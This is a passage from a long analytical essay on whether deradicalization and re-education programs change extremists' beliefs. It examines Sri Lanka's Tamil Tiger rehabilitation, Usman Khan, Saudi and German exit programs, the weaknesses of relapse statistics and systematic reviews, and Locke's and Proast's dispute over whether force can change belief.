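To detect whether a belief is fading, someone has to ask the person again after he has spent a year or two among his old friends without visits from an officer. His actions are also evidence if a pretender would avoid them. Testifying against former comrades is stronger evidence than attending a class because it requires a much greater sacrifice from someone who is secretly still loyal.

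### The Tamil Tigers

The best-known attempt to measure a change of belief in detained militants took place in Sri Lanka. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent state for the island's Tamil minority from 1983 until the army defeated them in May 2009. The government then sent about 12,000 people it had identified as members to rehabilitation centres. Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, who worked on the program and co-wrote the study of it, says the state regarded them as citizens whom terrorist leaders had "misled".

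The centres offered psychological counselling and classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics. Tamil businesspeople, athletes and film stars came to talk about how a Tamil could succeed without violence. One former fighter, Kopiga, entered the mandatory program after being injured in the last days of the war. She learned first aid and studied for her university entrance exam. In Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026), she credits the program with changing her attitude towards civilians and helping her find a decent job. It would be hard to feign such a change for sixteen years, though a former Tiger may still choose her words carefully when talking to a reporter.

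Webber, Chernikova and colleagues presented what they called the first empirical assessment of such a program in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017). They compared 490 detainees who received the full program with 111 who received a minimal version, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. The detainees answered questions at the beginning and end of the year, five on support for violent extremism and eleven on feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Reported extremism fell over the year in the full-program group, and it fell further than in the minimal group.

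In a second study, the researchers compared 144 Tamils who had taken no part in the uprising with 179 former fighters who had gone through rehabilitation and been released. The former fighters expressed significantly less extreme views than the matched community members.

Webber and colleagues explain the results in terms of personal significance, the sense that one matters. On this account, people who feel humiliated or useless look for a way to matter, and an armed group offers one. A man who learns a trade and meets respected Tamils who never fought has another way to matter, so he depends less on the cause. According to the McCain Institute's summary of the evidence, detainees reported feeling less insignificant after rehabilitation, and this was related to lower support for extremism and less nostalgia for their days in the group.

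If the explanation is right, a program can weaken a belief without refuting it, by removing the need for it. But the detainees reported both their feelings and their opinions in the same surveys. A detainee who wanted to seem cured would have said that he felt better about himself and no longer supported violence, and answers like his would have produced the same correlation.

### The conditions in which detainees answered

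The International Commission of Jurists' *Beyond lawful constraints* (2010) describes the detentions as the largest in the world connected with an internal armed conflict. The government was holding thousands of people without charge or trial, which the commission considered an arbitrary deprivation of liberty.

Human Rights Watch's *Legal Limbo*, based partly on interviews with more than a dozen detainees' families, reports that the government kept most independent observers out of the rehabilitation centres. Major General Daya Ratnayake, the official in charge of rehabilitation, rejected Human Rights Watch's allegations and told Inter Press Service that detainees could see their relatives and that UN and migration agencies were involved in the program.

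The most detailed criticism of the study appears in *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, an article republished by the Tamil diaspora organisation Ilankai Tamil Sangam. According to the article, UN investigators named eight rehabilitation centres where torture or sexual violence took place. Staff from the centres were present when the researchers collected their data. The criteria for release were unclear, and some families paid bribes to get relatives out. After release, many former detainees had to report to the authorities and received unannounced visits at home.

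A detainee in such a place could not know whether a wrong answer would lead to another year in detention or a beating. He also had little reason to believe a promise of confidentiality while a staff member stood nearby. The article's question of whether anyone in that position could meaningfully consent to a survey is fair, even if the researchers treated everyone politely.

The article also disputes the researchers' independence. The paper described them as "unaffiliated" with the government, but a 2013 report called one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, an adviser to the rehabilitation program, and other public sources said Hettiarachchi had led it. The numbers may still be accurate, but people with a stake in the program's reputation helped to evaluate it, in centres that outsiders could rarely enter to check.

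Another criticism is that some detainees may have scored low on extremism because they never believed in the LTTE's cause, not because the program changed them. Officials in the camps told people to declare themselves LTTE members if they had spent "even a day" with the group, and threatened those who didn't. Many who came forward had been forced to work for the LTTE or had joined only in the last days of the war. By the government's own count, only 1,351 detainees, roughly one in nine, had held leadership roles or been extensively involved in operations.

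### What the survey can still support

Pretence is a weaker explanation for the difference between the full and minimal programs than for the other results. Detainees in both programs were in custody and had reason to please the staff. If they pretended to the same degree, the pretence would cancel out when the researchers compared the two groups, and the additional fall in the full group would be real.

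But the two groups may not have pretended to the same degree. People in the full program spent a year learning what the staff wanted to hear. The groups may also have differed from the start, since assignment wasn't random. Global Press Journal reported that people with slight ties to the Tigers went directly to rehabilitation, while those with stronger ties went into custody first. Comparing people who got more rehabilitation with those who got less could therefore partly mean comparing conscripts with believers, although measuring the change in each person reduces this problem.

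Some evidence suggests that participants were not all just giving the answers the government wanted. Those who kept up social connections with other former fighters expressed significantly more extreme views, a difference the researchers would not have found if everyone had given the approved answer.

Pretence could easily explain the comparison after release, which looks like the stronger result because the former fighters were free and still less extreme than their neighbours. A former fighter who has to report to the authorities has more to fear from admitting sympathy for the cause than a neighbour who never fought. The former fighters had also seen the war up close, and some had been forced to fight, which could have turned them against the LTTE before they reached a centre.

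Detainees who got training, counselling and mentors reported a larger fall in support for violence than detainees who got little of these. It is plausible that some of them were sincere and that feeling useful again helped, but the survey cannot show how many were sincere or whether their views would survive a new conflict. Basra, in a review of prison programs for XCEPT (2022), considers the evidence of the program's success good, but adds that it followed the Tigers' complete military defeat. Few people still believe that an armed struggle will succeed after watching it fail. Webber and colleagues warn that former fighters who kept their old ties might radicalize again if the call for a separate state revived.

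A later study, *From Combatant to Civilian*, examined former fighters' wellbeing in two northern districts ten years after the war, and its results cast doubt on whether they had been successfully reintegrated into their communities. This finding concerns their lives more than their opinions. But if regaining a sense of significance had changed their minds, any who came home to no job and suspicious neighbors may have lost that sense again.

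### After the prisoners went home

The Korean War offers a clearer test because the prisoners left their captors' control completely. When the fighting ended in 1953, they could choose whether to go home. Most of the American prisoners had collaborated, at least in small ways, but only 21 of the about 4,400 who survived captivity refused to return. Those 21 went to China, and most of them later left.

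Even this choice is an imperfect measure of belief. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and feared a court martial. A man who had converted to communism might also have gone home to be with his wife. About two-thirds of the Chinese prisoners refused to return to China. But anti-communist prisoners had run many of their compounds and had beaten men who wanted to go back, so that figure doesn't show how many had freely rejected communism.

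The civilians who went through thought reform in Chinese prisons had faced longer and more intense pressure than most of the soldiers. Some of the Westerners Lifton interviewed still used their captors' terms when they reached Hong Kong, and some seemed unsure what they believed. A few years later, he found very few converts among them. Most had become critical of Chinese communism, though some still felt guilty or retained some respect for parts of what they had been taught. Many had apparently been sincere in prison but lost their new beliefs once the pressure ended and they went home to people who did not share them.

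According to Schein, approval from other people is part of what makes a new belief last. Allyn and Adele Rickett, an American couple who had been students in Beijing, could at least get that approval from each other. After their release in 1955, they said that they had been spies and that their punishment was just, and in 1957 they published *Prisoners of Liberation*, a sympathetic book about their imprisonment. They had passed information to American officials, so part of what they accepted in prison was true.

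Some converts may also have hidden their views because of pressure at home. In 1950s America, a former prisoner could lose his job for saying he admired Chinese communism. The number who openly stayed converted is therefore a lower limit on sincere conversions, while a count of detainees who profess the right opinion is usually an upper limit. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a state can confine people and change their politics in a way that lasts after they leave.

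### Usman Khan

Usman Khan pleaded guilty to terrorism offences after planning a militant training camp in Kashmir, and he served eight years. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers’ Hall Terror Attack* (2021), intelligence reports from his time in prison consistently described him as a leading extremist who bullied and radicalized others. In April 2018 a prison psychologist concluded that he was still strongly committed to extremism. Before his release, two strands of intelligence suggested that he meant to return to terrorism, and one of them suggested that he would carry out an attack.

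Khan left prison that December anyway. BBC News' *Fishmongers' Hall* reports that a court ruling had made his release automatic, so the Parole Board had no say. He did not need to convince anyone, though people often cite him as having faked his way out.

After his release from prison, Usman Khan convinced people that he had changed. Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme gave him a theological mentor and a practical one. He wore a GPS tag, kept away from his old associates and appeared to obey his release conditions. He told probation officers that he had only wanted to set up a mosque or a religious school, although he had pleaded guilty to something quite different. He also claimed to have challenged extremists in prison, when he had in fact radicalized others there. His probation officer gave these lies little weight. By November 2019, a nearly finished assessment, much less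 detailed than the psychologist's, suggested that his risk rating should fall markedly.

On 29 November Khan travelled alone to London for an event at Fishmongers' Hall. It was held by Learning Together, a Cambridge University program he had joined in prison, in which students and prisoners study together. At the event he stabbed to death Jack Merritt, who worked for the program, and Saskia Jones, a former student who had taken part in it. The inquest jury found that the agencies managing him had a "blind spot to Khan's unique risks due to 'poster boy' image".

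It is less certain that Khan had been planning violence all year. In September he moved from a probation hostel into a flat, and around then his practical mentoring abruptly stopped. He lost one of his few social contacts and his supervised internet access for job searches, and he became more isolated, which officials already knew was a risk for him. In mid-November he was upset when police officers came to photograph his DVDs and video games. Six days later he began buying items for the attack. The coroner considered it unclear whether the end of the mentoring had contributed. Khan may have feigned agreement from the start, or he may have begun to doubt his extremist views and then returned to them.

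Close monitoring did not show whether Khan had sincerely changed. The security service MI5 and the police had an open investigation into him throughout and saw no significant suspicious activity. The psychologist who assessed him in 2018 did better by comparing what he said with what he had done, and by distinguishing an absence of bad behaviour from evidence of good behaviour. Khan's probation officer thought Learning Together was a very positive influence on him, but did not know that he was doing no work for it.

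One attack cannot show that mentoring fails, because successful cases do not lead to inquests. The coroner saw examples of offenders who had benefited greatly from Learning Together and stressed that he did not want such programs to end.

### Should counsellors look for lies?

After the attack, people who work with extremists argued about whether counsellors should try to catch clients who are deceiving them. Acheson and Paul (2021), in *Hiding in plain sight?*, want staff to take on the problem, which they call disguised compliance. Their examples include Khan and Kujtim Fejzulai, who killed four people in Vienna in 2020 after taking part in a deradicalization program. (Austria's interior minister said that Fejzulai had deceived the program, but its staff replied that they had never considered him deradicalized.)

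The argument for counsellors looking for signs that a client is lying is that a lying client wastes their time at best, and at worst their good opinion will help the client get close to victims. A counsellor who sees a client every week also has more chances than anyone else to notice that the client's story has changed.

Other practitioners object that this would ruin the counselling, because a client who expects his counsellor to check up on him will reveal less, even about the doubts and violent thoughts he most needs to discuss. In Australia, clients spent months testing whether their mentors were sincere, and they might never have trusted a mentor who was also testing them.

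People are also bad at recognising lies. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The participants recognised 47 percent of lies and mistook 39 percent of true statements for lies. If 20 of a counsellor's 100 clients are pretending and he judges them with the same accuracy, he will catch about nine of them and wrongly suspect about 31 of the 80 honest ones. A man who has really changed may well decide that honesty was pointless if his counsellor doesn't believe him.

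These figures come from judging people, often strangers, by how they look and sound, rather than from checking facts. Much of the disagreement seems to disappear once lies are separated by subject. A client's account of his past can be compared with court records and prison reports, as the psychologist did with Khan's. There are no such records of his present beliefs, and he may not know himself what he will do when he is lonely and angry a year from now.

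It makes sense for someone to check a client's account of his crimes, but that person doesn't have to be his counsellor. Britain has moved in this direction since the attack. The probation officer who manages an offender is no longer allowed to write his extremism assessment, and psychologists now support those who do. The coroner thought psychologists should be more involved than this.

Acheson prefers to give a single team permanent responsibility for each offender, because pretence is harder to sustain with people who have known the offender for years, according to The National's *Terrorist prisoners study psychology to fool rehab professionals* (2021). Khan's case supports this argument, since the membership of the panel that managed him kept changing and some members had not seen the prison intelligence about him. But the same team can manage an offender for years without having his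 counsellor decide whether he goes back to prison.

Many programs also depend heavily on the counsellor's impression of the client. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, reports that only about half of practitioners use standard tools or set criteria to assess clients' progress. The rest may judge well, but a charming client can sway them more easily than if they relied on a checklist and a court file.

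### Paying for the right opinion

A program can encourage pretence by rewarding what people say they believe. Suppose 30 of 100 prisoners have really given up their extremist beliefs. If saying so has no consequences, perhaps 25 of them will tell the staff, and five others will falsely claim the same to be agreeable. Five in six of those who say they have changed are then telling the truth. Now suppose the prison offers early release to anyone who renounces their beliefs. All 30 will say they have changed, and perhaps 60 of the other 70 will too. The program can then report 90 successes instead of 30, although nobody else has changed their mind and only one in three of those counted is sincere.

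Program staff can no longer tell sincere participants from insincere ones, because both now say the same thing. Harder exams don't help much, because they select for people who study hard, and a committed extremist may study harder than someone who has lost interest in the subject.

The size of the reward also matters. A prisoner in Korea who wrote a pro-communist essay for a few cigarettes might wonder whether he partly meant it, but a man who renounces his cause to get out of prison four years early can explain his statement by the early release. Large rewards are therefore likely to produce many statements but little change of mind.

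A state can avoid some feigned compliance by rewarding conduct. Italy's 1987 law required terrorist prisoners to reject violence as a political method, which is easy to fake, but also to admit what they had done. The admissions gave prosecutors something to check and made it hard for the prisoners to return to their comrades. Conduct can be faked too, but prisoners who only pretend to have given up violence must still refrain from it to keep up the pretence.

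Likewise, someone who tells a chatbot that he has changed his mind has little reason to lie if he can close the window at any time, but a strong reason to lie if his parole officer will read the conversation.

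## What counts as success and how it is measured

Suppose a program had helped Jonas, who left his neo-Nazi group but kept its ideas about race. The police would find no new offences and count him as a success. A researcher who asked him about race would find his views barely changed. The program's records would show that he came to every session, his counsellor might be proud of him, and his neighbours would see a man with a job and a baby. But his exit would still be incomplete by EXIT-Germany's standard, because he kept the group's ideas.

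Programs and researchers mostly rely on six measures, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | New arrests or convictions | Offences that nobody detects, and beliefs |
| Attitude scales | What people say they believe | Pretence, and whether people act on their beliefs |
| Risk scores | An assessor's rating of known warning signs | Whether this particular person will offend |
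| Counsellor judgement | Details that only someone who knows the person would notice | Deception, and the counsellor's own stake in the result |
| Completion | Who stayed to the end | Whether staying changed anything |
| Reintegration | Work, housing, family and friends outside the movement | People who live ordinary lives and still support violence |

Recidivism gets the most attention because the public fears reoffending and because a clean record is harder to fake than a change of heart. But an offence is counted only if the police detect it. Maiberg (2025), in *Evidence or Instinct?*, notes that the figures depend on the resources of local intelligence services, so a country with weak police may report low recidivism. The figures also depend on which acts count as recidivism. Judge al-Hitar claimed that his debates in Yemen had persuaded 98 percent of the prisoners influenced by al-Qaeda.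 Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, found it unclear whether he would have counted a graduate who went to fight in Iraq as a failure.

Attitude scales measure belief more directly, but they depend on honest answers. That is a serious weakness in a Sri Lankan detention centre and a smaller one when volunteers rate a belief after talking to an AI model. Belief and conduct can also diverge. Logvinov (2021), in *Bilanz und Diskussion*, quotes a study in which nearly half of the people who chose to leave terrorism, and so would count as successes by conduct, were still very committed to the ideology.

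Assessors produce risk scores using tools that list warning signs and protective factors. Maiberg cites research showing that these tools organise information well but predict offences poorly. A score may also improve because someone has found a job, whether or not the job makes him less dangerous.

Counsellors know more about a client than any checklist can record, but they also have a stake in the client's success. Maiberg interviewed 12 practitioners in Europe and North America, some of whom trusted their professional intuition over the available tools. Practitioners also hesitated to guarantee results, because they could lose funding or credibility if a client relapsed. An organisation facing that risk has little reason to search hard for relapses.

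Program completion is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. *Deradicalisation in Germany* (Koehler, 2021) describes a 20-year-old who joined a program in prison and later attacked people with a knife in Dresden in October 2020, killing one. He met his counsellors before and after the attack, until the police arrested him, so an attendance record would have shown nothing wrong.

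Reintegration comes closest to what a former extremist might want for himself. *Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming* (McBride, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) treats it as the main goal and argues that it doesn't require a change of belief and isn't the same as one. But a man can hold down a job and be a good father while raising money for a terrorist group.

### EXIT-Germany's relapse rate

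The Daily Beast's *Neo-Nazi Dropouts* (2013) reported that EXIT-Germany had helped more than 500 right-wing radicals in 13 years, with a relapse rate below 2 percent "according to the group". On its website, EXIT-Germany now reports having helped more than 800 people as of 2022, with a relapse rate of about 3 percent.

The charity did the counting itself. Neither figure comes with a definition of relapse or the number of former clients the staff managed to trace. The follow-up period also varied, so that by 2013 someone who left in 2001 had had twelve years to relapse, while someone who left in 2012 had had one. Former clients are hard to trace because they move away and sometimes change their names. A counsellor at another German program explains in DW's *Germany* (2026) that people who leave successfully "fly under the radar" because they simply want to live their lives. A former client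 who has quietly gone back to extremism may be similarly hard to notice.

Krause and Wagner write that people who exit successfully do not relapse into political crime. This is partly true by definition, because staff could conclude that a former client who attacked someone had never really overcome the ideology. Their figure of 17 failed cases out of 902, or 1.9 percent, counts only cases that ended early, so it is not a relapse rate.

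EXIT-Germany says a government study found that it had a lower relapse rate than the domestic intelligence service's exit program and almost four times as many cases, but it does not give the two rates. Jungle World reported that the intelligence service's program took in 66 people in its first year and that 27 of the cases ended early, a dropout rate of 41 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for EXIT-Germany.

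A gap that wide probably has as much to do with when each organisation starts counting as with the quality of its help. According to Wichmann and Benneckenstein, EXIT-Germany treats a contact as a case only after the applicant has accepted its conditions and given a detailed account of his time in the movement, including his crimes. Staff then check his account, for example against independent sources. Many half-hearted callers must give up before they become cases, so they are not counted as cases broken off.

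Careful selection is reasonable for a small charity, but it makes the results look better because people who are turned away are not counted in a program's relapse rate. In July 2026, a 21-year-old suspected Islamist carried out a deadly attack on Berlin's Pride event. DW reports that he had recently attended two intake interviews with a deradicalization program. The head of Violence Prevention Network said the man had not seemed to want to leave the Islamist scene and would probably not have been accepted.

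### What would have happened anyway

A low relapse rate is impressive only if similar people relapse more often without help. Suppose 10 of a program's 500 clients relapse, a rate of 2 percent. If similar people relapse at 5 percent without help, 25 of the clients would have relapsed without the program, so it prevented 15 relapses and lowered the rate by three percentage points. If similar people relapse at 2 percent without help, the program had no effect.

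Some evidence suggests that reoffending rates are often low without help. In the Belgian sample, 2.5 percent of convicted terrorists were convicted of terrorism again. Horgan and Braddock give figures for 450 prisoners who were released early under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement without any attempt to change their beliefs. The police rearrested 16 of them for terrorist activity, which is 3.6 percent and roughly one-fifteenth of the reoffending rate among the region's ordinary prisoners.

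These prisoners had unusual reasons to behave. Their organisations were on ceasefire, and anyone who broke the conditions of release could be sent back to prison to finish his sentence. A neo-Nazi used to weekend street fights may also find it easier to relapse than a bomber. So we can't infer from the Northern Irish figure what EXIT-Germany's clients would have done without its help, but the figure does show that a rate under 4 percent is possible without anyone arguing with the prisoners about ideology.

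The same question arises when a program counts members instead of crimes. Maiberg reports that the Norwegian work with young racists and their parents measured success by the size of the group, which fell from 68 members to 15 between 1996 and 1999. But most of the participants were minors, and teenagers leave all sorts of groups as they grow up. Denmark counted how many people travelled to Iraq and Syria. The number fell, but the Islamic State group was also losing its territory at the time, which gave people less reason to go.

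### The Saudi figures

In Saudi Arabia, the interior ministry both ran the program and counted its failures. According to Horgan and Braddock, about 3,000 prisoners had taken part in some of the counselling, and 1,400 of them had renounced their beliefs and been released. Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who oversaw the program, told the researcher Christopher Boucek that fewer than 35 had relapsed, which is less than 2.5 percent of those released. Officials also said the program succeeded with 80 to 90 percent of participants, and that the rest had refused to take part or had failed, some because staff thought they were insincere.

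The relapse rate therefore covers only men whom the ministry had examined and judged safe. Prisoners who had carried out attacks could not earn early release, so the men who went home were less dangerous on average even before counselling. The program started after the attacks of 2003 and the count ended in November 2007, so even the earliest graduates had been free for only about four years. Nobody compared the released men with similar prisoners who had received no counselling.

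In the same month that the count ended, the United States sent Said al-Shihri home from Guantánamo Bay. He went through the Saudi program, and in January 2009 he appeared in a video as the deputy leader of al-Qaeda's new branch in Yemen. A few weeks later the Saudi government published a list of its 85 most wanted suspects, including 11 former Guantánamo prisoners who had been through the program. In 2010 a Saudi official said that about 25, or 21 percent, of the roughly 120 men returned from Guantánamo had gone back to militancy.

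The 2.5 percent and 21 percent figures could both be accurate because they describe different prisoners, though people often cite the men from Guantánamo as proof that the earlier figure was false. These men had spent years in American custody, and many had trained or fought abroad. Horgan and Braddock had already noted that they seemed to relapse more than other participants. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether 21 percent is a good result. It might be good if half of the men would have relapsed without the program, and bad if only a tenth would have.

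CEP's *From Caliphate to Prison* (2025) studied people who returned from Islamic State territory and found only individual cases of relapse so far. Its interviewees warned that reintegration can be judged only in the long term.

### How many people a fair test needs

The cleanest test of a program's effect would be to offer it to a random half of the people who qualify and compare the two halves. Because relapse is rare, the test would require a large number of people.

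As an illustration, suppose that 4 percent relapse without the program and 2 percent with it, so that the program halves the rate. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and they want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. On a normal curve, these two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is then:

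(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

In groups of that size, we would expect about 46 relapses without the program and 23 with it. With only 100 people in each group, we would expect four and two. Even if the program had no effect and the true relapse rate was still 4 percent, a group of 100 would have two or fewer relapses about 23 percent of the time by chance.

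At 30 to 40 new cases a year, EXIT-Germany would need roughly three to four decades to fill one of the two groups. It would also have to refuse help to the people in the other group, including some whose former comrades are looking for them, and no decent counsellor would agree to that.

Researchers could get around some of this. Several countries could pool their cases, or a program could give everyone help and randomly vary only one part of it, such as whether clients discuss ideology in the first month. Researchers could also measure something more common than relapse, which is one reason attitude scales are so popular. Everyone has a score, and scores can shift a little, so a study can detect a change with far fewer people. But it detects only a change in answers, and researchers can still only guess how many attacks that prevents.

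### What the systematic reviews found

Spending on deradicalization programs has grown much faster than knowledge of whether they work. Koehler reports that German federal funding for them rose from 300,000 euros in 2015 to 7.5 million in 2020. In a 2015 survey that Maiberg cites, only 12 percent of 55 programs provided any data on their effectiveness.

A systematic review searches for every study on a question and uses fixed quality standards to decide which to include. Lewis and colleagues conducted one on programs that tailor help to each participant, published by the Campbell Collaboration, which specializes in social policy reviews. They searched for work in seven languages and included 47 studies. To estimate effects, they accepted only experiments or strong comparisons between groups, and none of the 47 studies qualified.

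All 47 dealt instead with how programs operate. Lewis and colleagues found that programs ran better when agencies cooperated and when staff had training, relevant expertise and enough money. Political pressure and an excessive focus on risk hindered programs. A later article, *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025), adds that trust helps. These findings are useful to people running programs, but a program can run smoothly without changing anyone. The reviewers also looked at how mentoring affects ordinary violence, where there is more research, and the results were mixed.

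*Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, December 2025) reviewed work with people aged 19 or under outside the justice system. Only one of the 29 studies it included measured an effect. In that study, at-risk young people who got support at home as well as group sessions were less likely to join a violent extremist group than those who got group sessions alone. Their odds of joining were about 0.18 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 0.90, so the home support might have prevented nearly all the recruitment or very little of it.

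The reviewers judged this study to have a serious risk of bias and drew no conclusion about effectiveness. The study also compared more help with less help, so it could not have shown whether the group sessions were beneficial. Seven of the 29 studies looked at how programs were working in practice, including whether they ran as planned or reached the people they were meant for. Their results were positive, but they suggested that programs might have trouble reaching the young people most at risk. The reviewers add that the lack of evidence does not mean these programs are ineffective or that prosecution is a better choice.

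*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covers programs for people who are already radicalized. It used less strict inclusion criteria and kept 17 of 11,836 studies, including an early report on the Sri Lankan detainees. The review concluded that programs aimed at changing beliefs were harder to carry out, and on average less effective, than programs that helped people leave a group and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities did better than religious teaching or online efforts to challenge violent ideologies. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 produced mostly similar findings.

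This is the most direct evidence against relying on argument alone, but it is weak. According to the paper, the studies' flaws limit confidence in the results. Success may also have been easier to show for some programs than for others. A training course succeeds when its participants learn a trade, which is easier to achieve and verify than a change of religious conviction.

A review by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, sounds much more optimistic. It screened more than 83,000 documents, analysed 29 articles in full and concluded that programs "generally work", meaning that most participants in most programs reported or showed some improvement. But with one notable exception, the studies rarely used comparison groups, and people who have decided to leave a movement would often improve without a program. CREST's conclusion is therefore compatible with the Campbell review's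 finding that nobody has properly measured the effect.

There are almost no randomized trials in this field. *Preventing/Countering Violent Extremism Systematic Mixed Methods Review* (Baumgardner-Zuzik, DeYoung and colleagues, 2024) sorted the research into seven approaches and found one such trial. It fell under the approach of preparing families and communities to accept former extremists, so it did not test a way of changing the extremists themselves.

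### Success by whose standard?

Horgan and Braddock argued that evaluation was lacking because no program had stated what would count as success, outsiders could corroborate very little of the data, and nobody had studied the programs systematically. As a remedy, they proposed multi-attribute utility technology. Evaluators ask everyone with a stake in a program what it should achieve, weight the aims so that the weights add up to 1, score the program on each aim, and add up the weighted scores.

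Two people can agree on every fact about two programs and still disagree about which works better, because they weight the outcomes differently. Suppose program A scores 90 out of 100 for preventing relapse but only 20 for how well its participants' lives go afterward, while program B scores 70 and 80. An interior ministry that gives relapse a weight of 0.9 and later life 0.1 would prefer A, by 83 points to 71. A former extremist who cares equally about both would prefer B, by 75 to 55.

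The method requires people to state their aims, which is an improvement on a success rate alone. But Horgan and Braddock define a stakeholder as someone who has a reason to care about the decision and enough political power to influence it. Detainees have more reason to care than anyone, but they usually have no power. If evaluators leave them out, the authorities in Xinjiang could follow the whole procedure correctly and report success on the grounds that attacks have stopped, detainees have confessed and the villages are quiet.

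A re-education campaign aims to stop people from opposing the state, whether or not they have been persuaded, so it can count silence as success. Staff at an exit program would worry about a client who had gone silent. EXIT-Germany looks for a lasting new life built on democratic values. The program for Islamists that DW describes closes a case once the person has credibly rejected violence and can handle a crisis alone, which took seven years in one case. An exit counsellor might see a former participant's newspaper article attacking the government as a sign of recovery, but a camp official would record it as a relapse.

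### Does it matter for legitimacy whether a program works?

Effectiveness cannot make up for a wrongful method. If every detainee in the Xinjiang centres had gone home sincerely believing what the staff taught, locking people up for praying or growing a beard would have been no more acceptable. If anything, it would have been worse, since people who only pretended to agree could at least return to their own beliefs later.

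A program that would otherwise be acceptable can still be unjustified if it doesn't work. When a state makes a released prisoner attend counselling, it takes away some of his freedom and justifies this as protection for other people. If the counselling does nothing, that justification fails, however kind the mentor is. The more a program imposes on people, the stronger its evidence should be. EXIT-Germany imposes very little that its clients have not agreed to, so it can reasonably continue on weak evidence as long as it is honest about that weakness. Compulsory programs need stronger evidence, and the reviews have not found it.

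Governments may reply that they cannot wait for better evidence, because prisoners finish their sentences every month and nobody has measured the effects of releasing them without a program either. This is a good reason to offer counselling and test it properly, but a poor one for making a prisoner's freedom depend on it. A parole board that keeps a prisoner in for another year because he refused a course is relying on a benefit that no one has yet demonstrated.

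## When trying to change someone's beliefs is legitimate

A better program would answer the objection that compulsory counselling has no proven benefit, but many people feel that forcing someone to change their mind would still be wrong. One old explanation is that force cannot change anyone's mind.

### Whether force can change a belief

John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that governments should not use force to bring people to the true religion. His best-known argument has four steps:

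1. What sets a government apart from other people is its power to punish.
2. True religion requires sincere belief.
3. Punishment cannot produce sincere belief.
4. So a government cannot make anyone truly religious by punishing him.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that punishment cannot produce sincere belief. A man offered a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain will say that he does, but he can't believe it, however much he wants the money. Threatening him would work no better. Locke thought that only "light and evidence" could change an opinion. He insisted that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command", and had no objection to rulers arguing with their subjects, as anyone may do.

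Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690), agreed that a penalty is not a reason to believe anything. But he thought that most people took up their religion without much thought, out of upbringing or admiration for somebody, and then refused to hear anything against it. He argued that a moderate penalty could make them listen. A man fined for missing the sermon might start attending and be convinced by what he heard. Force would then have brought him to the truth "indirectly and at a distance".

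Proast ruled out burning, maiming, starving people in prison and seizing their estates, partly because cruelty makes the victims hate the religion and onlookers admire the victims. He wanted to use force only where gentler methods had failed, and only enough to make people of ordinary good sense consider the question. Similarly, Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme can require people convicted of terrorism to meet a mentor, but not to agree with the mentor.

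Locke pointed out in a second letter that the scheme punishes the wrong people. Dissenters who had thought hard about religion would pay the fine, while churchgoers who had never thought about it would not. A state that wanted to punish thoughtlessness would have to examine everyone.

There are other indirect ways to change a belief. On Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Nicholas Jolley recalls Pascal's view that people can't believe at will but can go to Mass and mix with believers until they come to share the faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* adds that force can stop people from hearing or reading things that would lead them astray. If a censor removes every book on one side of a dispute, a reader will weigh the remaining evidence and sincerely reach the conclusion the censor wanted, without being threatened.

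In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, Jeremy Waldron (1988) called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he agreed with Proast that force may change beliefs indirectly. He also pointed out that Locke's argument applies only to rulers who persecute people to convert them, not to those who do it to keep the peace. Interior ministries usually say they are keeping the peace.

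Scholars still dispute whether this is fair to Locke. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, considers Waldron badly wrong to claim that Locke identified with the persecutors' interests. But Proast and Waldron seem to be right that force can change beliefs. Many of the Westerners who went through thought reform in China apparently believed what they said in prison, but lost those beliefs after going home to people who did not share them. Such beliefs might last much longer if the government also controlled what people heard at home.

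Coercing people into a belief must be wrong for some reason other than that it fails. If that were the only reason, coercion would become acceptable as soon as somebody found a method that worked.

### Why it would be wrong even if it worked

Richard Vernon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that people want to hold right beliefs for the right reasons. Suppose the police beat a man until he sincerely believes that the earth goes round the sun. His belief is true, but the same beating would have made him believe the opposite, so he is no better able to tell truth from falsehood.

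Locke also argued that even if penalties could change people's minds, most rulers would be using them to spread error, because rulers disagree about religion as much as anyone. Suppose ten countries have ten different official religions, one of which is true. If every ruler converts his whole population, people in nine of the countries will be wrong, with no dissenters left to correct them.

Proast thought this irrelevant, because he was defending a ruler's right to promote the true religion, not whichever one the ruler believes. But a ruler can act only on what he believes. Alex Tuckness reads Locke's later writings as arguing that a rule to use force for the truth would apply to every ruler who feels sure of himself, and that many of them would be mistaken. A rule that governments may re-educate extremists has the same defect, since the governments in Beijing and Riyadh would apply it as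 confidently as the one in Berlin.

The argument is weaker against programs that target only violence. Governments disagree much less about whether bombing a market is murder than about which religion is true or who should be allowed to vote. But they do disagree about when rebellion is justified, so some risk of error remains.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Both arguments leave open which methods a government or anyone else may use. Three terms are useful here:

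- **Rational persuasion** is influence through reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject.
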